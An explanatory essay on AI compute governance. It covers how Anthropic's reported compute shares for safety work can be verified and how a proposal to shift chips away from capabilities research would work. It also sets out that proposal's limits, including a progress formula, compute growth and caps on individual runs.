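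Safety work took 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. Secondary accounts disagree about what another figure, 12%, measures. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean summary, gives it as the share of AI-led research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of research computing that went to AI-led work. A limit on AI research agents would depend on the share of computing that goes to AI-led work, so companies would have to publish their definitions along with their percentages.

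Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). The total is fairly easy to check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of the computing that five leading developers use, including what they rent from other companies. How a company divides its computing between purposes is harder to check because that depends on internal records. According to Park's summary, outside verifiers would need published categories and a chance to rerun the company's classification on a random sample of jobs. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to its internal data.

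A single week is also a small sample. A company could choose a week between big training runs, or just before one, and report quite different shares without falsifying any figures.

Financial accounts offer a rough check over longer periods. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If a company told regulators that it had moved most of its chips to serving customers, but told investors that research still accounted for most of its computing costs, one of the two statements would probably be false.

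### Moving computing away from capabilities research

Two months after Anthropic's publication, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed using such figures to slow AI development. A company would keep its data centers running but devote fewer of its chips to making models more capable. In their example, the share of a company's computing used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and the share used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to 51%.

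The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, and who, or which AI agent, started the job. Identifying the agent would let an auditor trace work that one agent passed to another. Entries for research would also link to the code and data. Jobs that run finished models would have their own entries, which would note whether the output later went into training.

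The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose, using AI classifiers for some of the sorting and people for the rest. Any work that improved capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also made models safer. This rule would prevent a company from relabeling a dual-purpose project as safety work, but some real safety research would also have to compete for the smaller share.

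Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its methods and an estimate of the errors. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear in documents where false statements have legal consequences, first the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later financial reports.

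An auditor could check the total GPU-hours in the log against the company's chips, cloud bills and electricity use, but these checks would not show whether the company had put a job in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen conclude that companies under pressure could manipulate the basic version, and they propose stronger audits.

Like a limit on a site's power, this approach restricts experiments as well as training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computing for research deserves more of the credit for Anthropic's recent progress than the evaluator METR gave it, and that this favors rules restricting such computing. The argument uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

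(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

By this formula, cutting capabilities computing from 66% to 20% of the total would slow software progress by about 42% if labor stayed the same. The real effect could be larger, since AI agents now do part of the labor and the cut would apply to their computing too. Progress would still continue, and to halve its pace through computing alone, a company would have to cut research computing by almost 80%.

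A limit on the share also weakens as the total grows. If a company's computing quadruples each year, as Anthropic's spending has, then after about ten months 20% of the new total exceeds 66% of the old one. Regulators would have to keep lowering the permitted share or cap the number of H100-equivalent hours instead.

A limit on the share also wouldn't stop any particular model from being trained. Anthropic now spends nearly $40 billion a year on computing, and 20% of that is about $8 billion. A run of 10^26 operations on B200 chips costs about $114 million, so the company could comply with the limit and still carry out about 70 such runs a year, or spend the whole $8 billion on one run. To prevent that, the law would also need to limit the size of each run.
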